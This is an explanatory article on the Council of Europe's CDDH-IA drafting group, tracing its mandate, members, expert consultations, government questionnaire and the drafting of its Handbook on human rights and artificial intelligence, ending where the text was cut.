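# The CDDH Drafting Group on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence (CDDH-IA)

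## What was the drafting group, and why was it set up?

The Drafting Group on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence (CDDH-IA) was a temporary group of government experts in the Council of Europe. The Council is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. The group's only task was to draft a handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence for officials and policymakers. Its parent committee, the Steering Committee for Human Rights, created it at the end of 2023 and adopted the finished Handbook in November 2025. CDDH is the committee's French abbreviation, and IA is French for AI.

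According to the Council of Europe's web page about the group, AI systems could strengthen the protection of human rights, but they also bring risks of discrimination, threats to democratic processes and misuse by states for repression. The organisation's member governments therefore invited the CDDH to work on the field. These reasons do not explain why almost five years passed between the CDDH's first decision to set up a group of this kind, in November 2019, and the first meeting of experts.

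### From the Committee of Ministers to a drafting group

The Committee of Ministers, in which every member government has a seat, takes the Council of Europe's decisions. Article 17 of the organisation's Statute allows the Committee to set up advisory and technical committees, such as the CDDH. It gives each one written terms of reference, which list the texts or events to deliver and a deadline for each. The CDDH's terms of reference for 2022–2025, published as the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH)* (2021), provide for two four-day plenary meetings a year, with representatives from all member states. An eight-member Bureau meets between plenaries to prepare them.

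The CDDH meets for eight days a year, which leaves a committee of its size little time to write long texts. It gives the writing to small drafting groups, then reviews their drafts before adopting them.

The resulting texts differ in legal weight. A treaty, which the Council of Europe usually calls a convention, binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation is not binding, but the Committee of Ministers adopts it and addresses it to governments. Under the Statute, the Committee may ask them what they have done in response. A handbook has less formal weight than either. It gathers existing law and standards and explains how to apply them, but creates no obligations. The CDDH can adopt a handbook without the Committee of Ministers' approval, though practice with guides varies. According to the Council of Europe's *Report, 99th meeting* (2023), the CDDH sent another practical guide, a toolkit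 on assessing the human rights impact of crisis measures, to the Committee of Ministers for possible adoption.

### CDDH-INTEL and its postponement

According to a Council of Europe (2020) paper on its AI work, the ministers' deputies adopted the CDDH's terms of reference for 2020–2021 at a meeting on 19–21 November 2019. The deputies asked the committee to prepare a handbook on human rights and AI, if appropriate, and to contribute to any standard-setting on AI that the organisation might undertake, meaning new norms for states in a treaty or in a non-binding text such as a recommendation. A week later, at its 92nd plenary, the CDDH decided to set up a drafting group, CDDH-INTEL, to do the preparatory work by 31 December 2021. It left the group's terms of reference and membership to the next plenary.

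In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers had already created a separate body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI first met on 18–20 November 2019, the same week the deputies gave the CDDH its task.

The committee's Secretariat, made up of Council of Europe staff, drew up a mandate for CDDH-INTEL in *Draft terms of reference for the CDDH Drafting Group* (Council of Europe, 2020). By 15 October 2021, the group was to write the handbook and contribute to standard-setting by CAHAI and the committee for media and the information society.

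The Bureau discussed this draft by video on 29 October 2020 and advised against going ahead. According to the Council of Europe's *Report, 104th meeting* (2020), the Bureau stressed the need to avoid duplication and to ensure that any CDDH activity added value. It thought the committee might do better to wait for the next two-year period, when other bodies would have reached their conclusions. In the paper it then put before the plenary, the Bureau called starting in 2021 "perhaps premature" and also wondered whether other bodies should do the work instead, with the CDDH's cooperation.

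The worry about duplication had a basis. A week before the Bureau met, the Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, had adopted seven reports on AI, covering subjects including policing, discrimination, health care and labour markets. Meanwhile, CAHAI was examining a draft feasibility study. The doubt about added value is harder to assess, because a practical guide for officials differs from a parliamentary report or a treaty, and the Bureau did not deny that such a guide was needed.

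The CDDH made the decision at its 93rd plenary, held online on 14–16 December 2020. According to the Council of Europe's *Report, 93rd meeting* (2021), the Secretariat told members that CAHAI's draft study pointed towards a combination of binding and non-binding instruments. The CDDH then agreed to ask the Committee of Ministers to postpone its AI mandate until 2022, so that its work could build on what CAHAI and others concluded in 2021. In the meantime, it would follow CAHAI's work through its focal point there, Tigran Galstyan of Armenia, and through national delegations and the Secretariat.

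So the plenary accepted the Bureau's argument about timing but kept the handbook rather than giving it to another committee. It was also willing to start new groups, since at the same meeting it established one on human rights and the environment and told it to update an existing manual and draft a non-binding instrument. CDDH-INTEL was left without terms of reference or members.

### The treaty negotiations and the new mandate

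The wait lasted longer than the CDDH had proposed. In the terms of reference for 2022–2025, the Handbook was the sixteenth of 21 deliverables, with a deadline of 31 December 2024. The Committee of Ministers had approved the second half of that mandate only provisionally, so the deadline could still change. The terms no longer included the task of contributing to standard-setting on AI. They contain no explanation, but the most likely one is that the job now clearly belonged elsewhere. CAHAI had finished its work at the end of 2021, and its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022 to negotiate a treaty.

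The treaty, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A framework convention sets out general principles and obligations and leaves each party considerable freedom over how to carry them out. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), which cover 2024 and 2025, required the CAI to complete the draft by 30 April 2024. The CAI also had to complete HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, by 31 December 2024. Canada, Japan and the United States could attend the negotiations as participants without a vote, and Argentina, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay could attend as observers.

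The CAI also had instructions to coordinate with other Council of Europe committees dealing with AI and to give them guidance in line with the legal framework it was developing. This affected the Handbook, because if the CDDH had written it during the negotiations, the Handbook would have explained rules that the CAI could still change.

In 2023 the Committee of Ministers cut the CDDH's mandate short, as it did for its other intergovernmental committees, and prepared new terms for 2024–2027. The Secretariat's draft of 2 June 2023, the Council of Europe's *Elements for the CDDH terms of reference 2024-2027* (2023), postponed the Handbook's deadline by a year, to 31 December 2025. The CDDH discussed the draft at its 98th plenary later that month and, according to the Council of Europe's *Report, 98th meeting* (2023), agreed to return at its next meeting to the question of how best to proceed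 with the "proposed Handbook", in the light of the CAI's progress on the treaty. The CDDH had put off its work in 2020 to await a feasibility study, which led to the treaty negotiations.

On 23 November 2023 the Committee of Ministers adopted the new terms of reference, published in French as the Council of Europe's *Mandats pour le CDDH et le DH-SYSC (2024–2027)*. The Handbook was now deliverable six and had the top priority rating. The CDDH responded at its 99th plenary, from 28 November to 1 December 2023, by adopting terms of reference for three new drafting groups, including the CDDH-IA. It also elected Alfonso Brezmes of Spain to chair the CDDH-IA and named ten states whose experts would have their costs paid.

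When the Council of Europe recorded the decision, it added a condition that the other two groups did not have, which was that the CDDH-IA would prepare the Handbook "subject also to the results of the work" of the CAI. The phrase could mean that the Handbook had to take account of the treaty, or that the CDDH might reconsider the project if the CAI's results made it unnecessary.

### The one-sentence mandate

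The group's own mandate, a single sentence in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference for the CDDH Drafting Group* (2024), does not include the condition. The CDDH-IA must draft the Handbook by 31 December 2025, drawing on developments in the member states, the Council of Europe and other international organisations concerned with the subject. The CAI's results would count as developments within the Council of Europe, so the group had reason to use them even without the condition.

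The 2023 mandate is narrower and firmer than the 2019 version. The 2019 task left the CDDH to judge whether a handbook was appropriate, while the 2023 text is an instruction to write one. The 2023 text also omits the standard-setting half of the earlier task, so the CDDH-IA had no mandate to propose a recommendation or draft additions to the treaty. The sources changed slightly, from "other fora" to other relevant international organisations. The text does not specify how long the Handbook should be, which rights or uses of AI it should cover, or whether it should address companies as well as states, so the group had to decide these matters under the CDDH's supervision.

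### The rules the group worked under

For everything else, the mandate refers to the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), which sets the general rules for such bodies and has been in force since 1 January 2022. The French text of the mandate cites it as CM/Res(2021)13, apparently by mistake. According to the Council of Europe's *General overview* of its committees, a consolidated version of the resolution now governs these committees.

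The resolution applies to the CDDH-IA *mutatis mutandis*, or with the changes its situation requires. This qualification matters because the group's formal category is not obvious. In the agenda for the 99th plenary, the Secretariat listed the draft mandates as terms for "possible new subordinate bodies". But under the resolution, the Committee of Ministers approves the terms of subordinate bodies, and the CDDH adopted these itself. In the 2024–2027 mandate, the Committee of Ministers named two subordinate structures, a committee of experts on the European Convention system and, conditionally, a drafting committee on the environment. The Council of Europe's *Revised Terms of reference for the CDDH and the DH-SYSC (2024–2027)* (2025) did not add the CDDH-IA. The group fits better under another provision of the resolution, which lets any committee appoint a drafting committee and applies the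 rules to it, also *mutatis mutandis*.

A subordinate body may include all member states or only some, and may also include independent experts. When a parent committee selects a limited number of states, it must consider geographical balance, the variety of legal systems where relevant, and rotation. States that are not selected may still send representatives at their own expense. Other bodies can attend as participants or observers. They cannot vote, but they may make proposals, which can go to a vote if a member sponsors them.

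A quorum is two-thirds of the members, including those attending online. This rule is awkward to apply to a group with ten funded states that is also open to the rest, because the resolution does not settle which states count as members for the quorum. When the CDDH created its environment group in 2020, it specified that states paying their own way would take part on an equal basis with the funded ones.

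Each state has one vote and independent experts have none. The CDDH, as a steering committee, decides by two-thirds of the votes cast. Bodies below that level, such as drafting groups, may vote only on procedure, by simple majority. On substance, they must reach unanimous conclusions or, if they cannot, make a majority recommendation and report the dissenting opinions. If a government objects to a paragraph, a drafting group must therefore find other wording or pass the disagreement up to its parent committee.

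Committees work in English and French, the Council of Europe's official languages. A member may speak another language but must then arrange interpretation into English or French.

A committee normally elects its own chair and vice-chair, but a parent committee may appoint the chair of a subordinate body. The CDDH chose the CDDH-IA's chair this way. To be elected, a candidate needs the votes of two-thirds of the members with voting rights in the first ballot, a simple majority of them in the second, or the most votes in the third. The term is one year and can be renewed once.

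Committees meet in private but must publish their documents, including meeting reports, unless they classify them for a stated reason. They may appoint a rapporteur to prepare a text and, if the budget allows, hold hearings with outside organisations and experts.

### The five meetings

The group met for three days each time:

- 25–27 September 2024
- 13–15 November 2024
- 4–6 February 2025
- 1–3 April 2025
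- 7–9 October 2025

The treaty was complete by the first of these dates. The Committee of Ministers had adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September, less than three weeks before the experts met. HUDERIA was still unfinished and was due at the end of the year.

The sequence suggests that the CDDH held the group back until the treaty was finished, which would be consistent with all its decisions since 2020, but it never gave this as the reason. It came closest in June 2023, when it tied its discussion of how to proceed to the progress of the negotiations, and that December, when it attached the condition. Neither decision required the treaty to be adopted before the group first met. The start in September 2024 left the group fifteen months, with fifteen days of meetings, to produce the Handbook.

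## Who took part, and whom did the group consult?

The ten states whose experts had their costs paid were the Czech Republic, Estonia, Georgia, Germany, Luxembourg, Montenegro, Norway, Slovenia, Spain and Türkiye, according to the Council of Europe's report on the plenary that created the group. Several other member states attended at their own expense. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the first meeting lists 13 states, which were these ten plus Greece, Poland and the United Kingdom. Its *Meeting Reports* from November 2024, April 2025 and October 2025 show 16 states at the second meeting, 14 at the fourth and 14 at the fifth.

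| Meeting | Funded states present | Other states present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, September 2024 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Second, November 2024 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Fourth, April 2025 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Fifth, October 2025 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Even the November meeting drew only about a third of the Council of Europe's 46 member states. Nineteen different states appear across the four lists. France, Italy and the Netherlands are on none of them, although all three later sent the group detailed accounts of their courts' decisions.

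Luxembourg, Georgia and Slovenia had funded places, but Luxembourg attended only one of these four meetings, and Georgia and Slovenia attended two each. Greece, Poland and the United Kingdom attended all four without one of the ten funded places. Seven states sent at least one person who attended all four meetings: the Czech Republic, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. The United Kingdom sent seven people over the four meetings, and only one of them came twice.

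Most of the members were lawyers, and many worked on cases at the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. Estonia and Spain sent their government agents, the officials who represent a state in cases brought against it there. The Czech Republic, Croatia, Georgia and Montenegro sent staff from the offices that do this work. Most of the others came from justice or foreign ministries, or from their countries' permanent representations in Strasbourg.

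Few members held posts connected with technology. Greece sent a foreign ministry lawyer and an official from its foresight secretariat. The United Kingdom twice sent its foreign ministry's lead on technology and human rights, and a Romanian state secretary for research, innovation and digitalisation attended the second meeting. Azerbaijan sent two members of its State Security Service to each of the last two meetings.

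A group with this background probably knew the Convention's case law well. It was more likely to need help with the technology and with economic and social rights, which fall mainly under a separate Council of Europe treaty, the European Social Charter.

### The officers

The CDDH elected Alfonso Brezmes as chair. He was Spain's agent before the Court and headed the human rights area of a department in the Spanish justice ministry. The group elected Tim Kolk, Estonia's agent, as vice-chair at its first meeting. The CDDH had already elected Kolk to its Bureau at the plenary that created the group.

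The group put off choosing a rapporteur, who would be responsible for preparing the draft text, until its second meeting and left open the possibility of appointing several. In November 2024 it appointed one, Sofia Kastranta, a legal counsellor at the Greek foreign ministry, by acclamation. Greece was not one of the ten funded states.

Daniel Pap, a Council of Europe administrator, was the group's secretary. He had left the post by the final meeting, where the group thanked him as its "former Secretary". The attendance list for that meeting does not name a successor. David Milner, the secretary of the CDDH, attended this and the earlier meetings for the Secretariat.

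### What the first experts advised

On 25 September 2024, the first day of its first meeting, the group heard from four academics or researchers and four representatives of Council of Europe committees. The Secretariat recorded their advice in the Council of Europe's *Summary of the exchange of views with external independent experts* (2024).

Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at Slovenia's Jozef Stefan Institute, explained how an AI system works. Developers use data to build a model, often with machine learning. The system then applies the model to new input to produce an output, such as a prediction or decision, which affects the world outside the system. Grobelnik warned that even expert operators do not fully understand advanced models, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for the results.

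One member asked whether an AI system could engage in misuse without human involvement. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, cautioned against treating such systems as if they were people. He described them as statistical tools that process patterns in very large datasets, and said they had no self-awareness and were not capable of intentional misuse. However, a system can violate someone's rights without intent. Grobelnik had already pointed out that autonomous systems may act without immediate human oversight.

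Alberto Quintavalla of Erasmus University Rotterdam advised the group against examining one right at a time, because the same technology can help one right and harm another. His examples were smartwatches and digital pills that track a patient's health, which may improve care but also collect intimate data and harm the environment. A patient who withdraws consent to the data collection may lose the medical benefit. He recommended handling such conflicts in a structured way through the principle of proportionality, under which a court or government weighs the competing rights.

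Miriam Kullmann, a professor of labour and social security law at Utrecht University, gave similar advice when a member asked how to identify the core areas of economic and social rights. She suggested choosing themes and grouping the relevant rights under each. At the same meeting, after a discussion based partly on the experts' remarks, the group decided that the Handbook would examine AI sector by sector.

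Quintavalla raised two further problems that the group left open that week. The first was that private companies develop most AI, but human rights treaties bind states. States have a duty to protect people from harm by private actors, and companies have voluntary guidelines, but he thought it too early to judge how well these work. The second was that the Council of Europe does not recognise a separate right to a healthy environment, so a person harmed by AI's use of energy or water would have to rely on another right, such as privacy, and show that they were personally a victim.

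Kullmann was also a member of the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors how states apply the European Social Charter. She went through the Charter's articles in detail. If an employer uses AI to monitor performance or dismiss staff, workers are still entitled to notice and a valid reason. If a system takes account of trade union membership, it may deter people from joining a union. Eligibility for social assistance should depend only on need, whether an official or an algorithm assesses it.

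Kullmann and Quintavalla both cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used algorithms to look for fraud. The algorithms disproportionately flagged people with a foreign or second nationality, many of whom faced wrongful penalties. The case was useful to the group because it involved a public authority, a familiar kind of benefit and several rights.

The committee representatives described texts that existed or were being drafted. Peter Kimpián, secretary of the committee for Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, said the convention covered 55 states and allowed individuals to contest automated decisions. Andrin Eichin's committee was drafting guidelines on generative AI and freedom of expression. Jan Spoenle, a German judge, presented a 2018 ethical charter on AI in courts and a 2023 assessment tool with 29 questions for judicial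 officials and IT managers to ask before introducing a system.

With so many texts available, members asked what the Handbook would add. Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the CAI during the treaty negotiations, said it could help readers understand their rights, as the Council of Europe's Guide to Human Rights for Internet Users does, but should emphasize remedies because it remained unclear how to obtain redress. Another expert said that if the Handbook was for people without legal training, it should agree in substance with HUDERIA, the CAI's risk assessment method, and use accessible language.

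Schneider's comparison with a guide for internet users did not quite fit the readers the group chose. Such a guide is written for people whose rights are at stake, but the group decided that week to write for government officials and policymakers. The advice on remedies would tell them what redress the state has to provide.

### The later exchanges

At its second meeting, the group heard from three people within the Council of Europe. They were Charlotte Altenhoener-Dion, from the office of the Commissioner for Human Rights; Bianca Boji-Tahvanainen, a senior lawyer at the Court; and Sabine Salloch, from a group drafting a text on AI in biomedicine and health.

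The members also decided that they needed more expertise on economic and social rights, so they instructed the chair and the Secretariat to engage Kullmann as an independent consultant. She was the only invited expert the group decided to engage in this way, and she later took part in the fourth and fifth meetings online.

For the third meeting, the group asked for speakers on law enforcement, immigration, employment and education. On 5 February 2025, it heard five people, whose advice appears in the Council of Europe's *Summary of exchange of views with experts of the 3rd meeting* (2025).

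Ana Beduschi, a law professor at the University of Exeter, covered migration. Facial recognition may be less accurate for people with darker skin, so a border system could misidentify a traveller and lead officials to refuse entry. The Convention's right to a fair trial does not cover immigration decisions, but its right to an effective remedy does. Beduschi argued that this right means little to people who do not know that AI was used in their case, because they have no reason to suspect an error and so cannot challenge it. She also noted that the Framework Convention's exception for national security does not release states from their other human rights obligations.

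Gwendolen Morgan of Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes, said that courts were already dealing with cases on algorithmic management, including biased shift assignments and restrictions on access to delivery platforms. She advised employers to test and audit their systems regularly, to explain automated decisions to the people affected, and not to rely only on the supplier's assurances. A member asked how anyone could compare a system's bias with human bias in the same job. Morgan answered that this would require more openness about the data and how the system works, and people able to interpret that information.

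Marie-Anne Persoons, who chaired the Council of Europe's education committee, warned that heavy use of AI could lead to mediocrity and discourage original thinking. She also feared a divide between pupils taught only online and those who can afford face-to-face teaching. She thought schools should use AI only to improve teaching and learning, not for commercial or surveillance purposes.

The speaker closest to law enforcement was Eva Pastrana, head of the Council of Europe's Criminal Justice Division. She presented a 2024 recommendation on AI in prisons and probation, which says AI should support human contact between staff and offenders but never replace it. According to the summary, her advice did not extend to policing, where governments use AI for facial recognition and crime prediction, among other purposes. The group seems to have received little advice on that part of its request.

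Nathalie Stadelmann, from the office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, explained the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. These set out states' duty to protect people, companies' responsibility to respect people's rights, and the need for remedies when harm occurs. Under the principles, companies should identify risks, act on them, check whether the action worked and report the results, repeating this process throughout their operations. Stadelmann said it was critical for companies to involve the people affected, including marginalised communities.

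Rafael Bustos Gisbert was the only speaker at the fourth meeting, which he joined online. He is a constitutional lawyer and Spain's member of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional matters. The group later used the Secretariat's summary of this session when it examined the Handbook's section on elections and referendums. The report on the fifth meeting records no similar exchange.

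The group heard 17 people in total, ten of whom represented Council of Europe bodies. Hearing from these bodies helped the group avoid contradicting or repeating the organisation's other work, which the Bureau had worried about in 2020. None of the 17 represented a company that builds AI or an organisation of people affected by it.

### The questionnaire to governments

The group also asked the member states for practical examples to use in the Handbook and for information on how their legal systems were dealing with AI's effects on human rights. At its second meeting, it revised and approved a questionnaire from the Secretariat, with replies due by 27 January 2025.

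One of the two questions was whether the country's courts had decided any cases involving AI and human rights. If so, the government was to describe the facts, the technology, the rights at issue, the court's reasoning, and any reference to the European Convention, the Social Charter or other international standards.

The Council of Europe's *Compilation of replies to the questionnaire to member States on human rights* (2025), dated 31 January, lists 24 states, just over half the membership. Two of them, Denmark and Malta, did not answer the question about court cases. Five of the ten funded states (Estonia, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Slovenia) are missing, so some of the governments most involved in the drafting had supplied no national examples by then.

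At least seven states, including Cyprus, Georgia and Lithuania, reported no relevant cases. Lithuania said its officials had searched by keyword because its court information system has no code for cases on AI and human rights.

The Netherlands provided some of the strongest material. Its government had used a system called SyRI to combine data from several sources and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance because the system was too hard to inspect and verify. In another Dutch case, a court found that a system for selecting students for checks on their housing grants discriminated indirectly, and it refused to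 admit the evidence from those checks.

Greece reported a 2024 judgment about a person who had applied for a grant to buy design software and equipment. An automated evaluation gave the application a low score, and the authorities rejected it. They argued that they did not have to give specific reasons because no human had taken part in the calculation, so an error was not logical. Greece's Council of State disagreed. It held that if someone challenges such a decision, the authorities must disclose the critical steps of the calculation and the facts they fed into it, so that the applicant and the judge can check whether the decision was lawful.

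The Greek judges had drawn on an Italian court's approach to the same problem in a 2019 judgment, which Italy included in its own reply. In that case, an algorithm had assigned teachers to subjects they had never taught and to provinces far from home. Italy's Council of State found that nobody could understand the algorithm's criteria, and that this breached the principles of impartiality and transparency.

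In a more unusual case from Latvia, a driver accused of refusing a drug test denied having been at the wheel and said that two people had swapped seats. The defence submitted a ChatGPT simulation of how quickly they could have done so. The court reran it with the model of the car and the people's ages, heights and weights, obtained an estimate of seven to nine seconds, and acquitted the defendant. The prosecutor appealed. Latvia did not present this as a case about AI and human rights, but a court's reliance on a chatbot's estimate raises a question about fair trials.

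Many of the best examples did not clearly involve AI, which was a weakness in a handbook on the subject. Greece stated that its case involved only automated calculation, not AI or machine learning. The Netherlands noted that none of its courts had formally decided whether the systems before them were AI. The legal reasoning could still apply, since an unexplained score causes the same difficulty whether it comes from a simple formula or a complex model. But the Handbook was to use the Framework Convention's definition of an AI system, so the group would have had to explain why it was citing cases that might fall outside that definition.

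For the fourth meeting, the Secretariat turned the court decisions into a table. The members continued discussing how to use the replies but postponed a decision until they had more information from the Secretariat. The report on the final meeting mentions no further decision on this.

### Civil society and other outside bodies

The Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, attended the second, fourth and fifth meetings as a participant. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions attended the same meetings as an observer. Its members are public bodies, set up by states but independent of government, that promote and monitor human rights.

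Neither organisation is listed as attending the first meeting, where the group settled the Handbook's legal basis and readership. The only observer there was the International Council on Environmental Economics and Development, which sent three people and returned for the final meeting. The Council of Europe's Advisory Council on Youth and the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights attended the first meeting as participants. In April 2025, when the group examined a draft section on immigration and border control, the participants included the UN refugee agency and the fundamental rights office of Frontex, the EU's border agency, and Mexico attended as an observer.

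The Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the Draft Handbook on human rights* (2025) contains written comments on the early chapters from the Conference, the Network and six governments. When the group amended the draft at its final meeting, it took account of written and oral proposals from members, participants and observers.

An organisation with neither status had no comparable route. The reports on the first, second, fourth and fifth meetings record no open public consultation, nor does the Council of Europe's *CDDH Drafting Group on AI advances on Handbook on Human Rights* (2025), which describes the third. The CDDH later debated criteria for holding such consultations.

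The Council of Europe had used an open call in its earlier work on AI. CAHAI, the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty, ran a public survey from 30 March to 29 April 2021, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2021) published a guide with model answers for respondents. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL represented the Conference of INGOs at the CDDH-IA's last two meetings. CAHAI had a stronger reason than the CDDH-IA to consult widely, because it was preparing elements of a legal framework that could bind states. An open call could still have brought the CDDH-IA evidence from people subject to automated decisions, whose experience otherwise reached the group through experts, governments and the organisations it admitted.

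## How did the group write the Handbook?

The group decided most of the Handbook's design at its first two meetings, in September and November 2024, and spent the other three on the text. The Secretariat prepared the early papers. Once the group had agreed on an outline, the rapporteur, Sofia Kastranta, presented the draft in instalments. Governments and outside bodies sent written comments before each of the last three meetings, the group discussed them in Strasbourg, and Kastranta revised the text for the next round.

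### The choices of the first meeting

The group began with the Council of Europe's *Discussion Paper* (2024), which the Secretariat had prepared three weeks earlier. The Secretariat attached a list of 14 Council of Europe bodies with AI projects under way or planned, and suggested that the Handbook might add most by focusing on subjects that other bodies had explored little.

The group then had to choose which law the Handbook would explain. Besides the Framework Convention, the new treaty on AI, the Secretariat listed 17 treaties that might be relevant, nine from the Council of Europe and eight from the United Nations. The Secretariat favoured the European Convention on Human Rights over the Framework Convention as the main reference, for three reasons. The negotiators had designed the Framework Convention for countries outside Europe as well, so its approach did not rest specifically on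 the European Convention. They had also made political choices about states' duty to regulate companies and about national security. Finally, some member states would probably not have ratified it by early 2026.

The CDDH had its own reasons to prefer the European Convention. During the treaty negotiations, its chair had raised concerns about the draft's terminology, which differed from the European Convention's, its lack of any reference to remedies, and its treatment of positive obligations (states' duties to take active steps to protect people's rights). A handbook that started from the European Convention could cover all three more fully.

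The group chose the European Convention, the European Social Charter and the Framework Convention as the Handbook's legal basis, and agreed to use other instruments where appropriate. By including the Charter, the group answered the Secretariat's question about whether to cover economic and social rights.

The Secretariat had suggested government officials and policymakers as the Handbook's main audience, with judges and lawyers as a possible second audience. The group named only officials and policymakers. Because these readers might know little about AI, the group decided to include a short section on technical concepts, using the Framework Convention's definition of an AI system.

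The group also decided to organise the Handbook by sector, such as healthcare or education, but the English and French versions of the Council of Europe's report on the meeting differ. Only the French version describes the decision as provisional ("provisoirement") and mentions that the group preferred this structure to a right-by-right analysis. Neither version obviously takes precedence, but the difference had no practical effect, because the group endorsed an outline organised by sector in November.

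### From nine sectors to eight

The chair and the Secretariat were tasked with preparing that outline, which appeared on 24 October 2024 as the Council of Europe's *Draft Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2024). For each of nine sectors, a table listed some uses of AI, the relevant rights, and any Council of Europe bodies already working on the subject. In social services and welfare, for example, the uses included automated eligibility assessments and fraud detection. The rights were private life under the European Convention, and social security and social assistance under the Charter.

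The group's revised version, the Council of Europe's *Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a six-page outline despite its title. The October version had restricted the Handbook to current uses of AI, but the group added uses "reasonably in prospect". It also added a brief acknowledgement, without analysis, that AI can help protect human rights. The group removed a planned catalogue of good practices from member states, but at the same meeting it approved a questionnaire asking governments for practical examples.

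Seven sectors remained. The group removed housing and urban planning, and taxation, and listed them as possible additions along with democratic processes and public administration. Of these, only democratic processes reached the first edition.

The reports on the first, second, fourth and fifth meetings give no reason for leaving out the other three. Public administration would have overlapped with almost every other sector, but the omission of taxation is harder to understand. The October table listed no Council of Europe body working on AI in taxation, so the subject fitted the Secretariat's suggestion to concentrate on neglected ones. Taxation also seems to meet the criteria in the Council of Europe's *Public governance sectoral analysis*, the online version of the Handbook's sector part. These are that AI may seriously threaten human rights in the sector, and that its use there is advanced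 or can reasonably be expected. Two experts had already told the group how the Dutch tax authorities' search for fraud had harmed families. Lack of time may be the reason, since the group had three meetings left and seven sectors to draft.

### The questions left open

At its first meeting, the group had postponed decisions on four subjects: the private sector, national security, national defence and the environment.

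The October outline had a separate part for companies and national security. In November the group moved the discussion of companies into the general part of the Handbook, where it later became its own section, and agreed to discuss companies under individual sectors where appropriate. Both outlines identified a recurring conflict. People affected by an AI system may need to know how it works, but the developer may claim that this is a trade secret, which the European Convention's right to property may protect. The finished Handbook has a section on balancing the rights of businesses.

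In November, the group dropped the separate part on national security and removed the words "national security" from the title of the law enforcement sector. But the March 2025 draft covered intelligence services, counterterrorism and national security operations under law enforcement and public security. National defence appears in neither outline, and the Handbook has no section on it.

There was some support for covering the environment. A representative of the Advisory Council on Youth had urged the CDDH to have the group consider it, and the Secretariat cited an estimate that a service like ChatGPT, answering 11 million requests an hour, would cause 12,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. However, Alberto Quintavalla had pointed out that the group would have to rely on other rights to address the subject. The CDDH was also still considering whether to propose a new instrument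 on human rights and the environment. Both outlines left the subject for possible future editions.

The group also had to decide how to use HUDERIA, the CAI's risk assessment method. The method was unfinished when the CAI's secretariat presented it at the first meeting. The discussion paper suggested using HUDERIA to help authorities find and manage risks, and the Handbook to explain what the law required. The CAI adopted the method on 26–28 November 2024, two weeks after the group had endorsed its outline. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the example of a recruitment system biased against certain groups, where the response might be to adjust the algorithm or add human controls.

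In comments on the first draft, Germany asked for HUDERIA to feature prominently in the section on business because it explicitly addresses private actors. The introduction to the finished Handbook does not mention the method, but the sector part recommends it as a possible framework for identifying, preventing and reducing risks in every sector. The Secretariat had thought HUDERIA would not yet be relevant to states that had not joined the Framework Convention. The Handbook is also for officials in those states, so it may introduce some of them to the method before their governments ratify the treaty.

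### Three rounds of drafting

In November 2024 the group told Kastranta which sections to draft first. New text followed at each of the remaining meetings.

| Meeting | New text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Third, February 2025 | Introduction, general issues, business and human rights, administration of justice, healthcare, social services and welfare | None |
| Fourth, April 2025 | Technical concepts, law enforcement and public security, immigration and border control, education, labour and employment | All sections from February |
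| Fifth, October 2025 | Democratic processes | All earlier sections |

The plan had included a concluding chapter on likely future uses of AI, the sectors the group had postponed, and subjects such as the environment and culture. In April 2025 the group dropped the chapter and asked Kastranta to include some of the material in the introduction. The Council of Europe's report on the meeting gives no reason. The chapter would mostly have listed what the Handbook left out, which would not have helped an official looking for guidance.

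The introduction includes little of this material. It states that the Handbook covers "reasonably foreseeable" uses of AI as well as current ones, but those words were already in the February draft. It does not mention future editions, the environment or the sectors that the group left out.

### Written comments and their effect

The Secretariat collected the comments on each draft in a single document. The compilation for the third meeting is dated 3 February 2025, one day before the meeting began, and the one for the fourth is dated 28 March, four days before that meeting. Members probably had little time to study one another's proposals in advance.

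Many of the governments' comments concerned legal precision. Germany changed "protect" to "respect" in a line about companies, in keeping with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It also objected to using the term "high-risk", which comes from the European Union's AI Act and does not appear in the Framework Convention. Germany said that many non-EU states that had negotiated the treaty rejected the category.

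In March, Czechia pointed out that the law enforcement section mentioned restrictions on movement but left freedom of movement out of its list of affected rights. It also asked the group to add decryption to the police uses of AI. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court had held that a duty to help the authorities decrypt private communications interfered with the right to private life.

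A paragraph in the introduction shows how such comments could affect the text. In the February version, it stated that the European Convention and the Social Charter set basic standards "for Council of Europe member States". Switzerland objected that this implied every member state had ratified both treaties, when some had not ratified the Charter. It asked for either an explanatory footnote or the deletion of those words, according to the Council of Europe's compilation of February comments.

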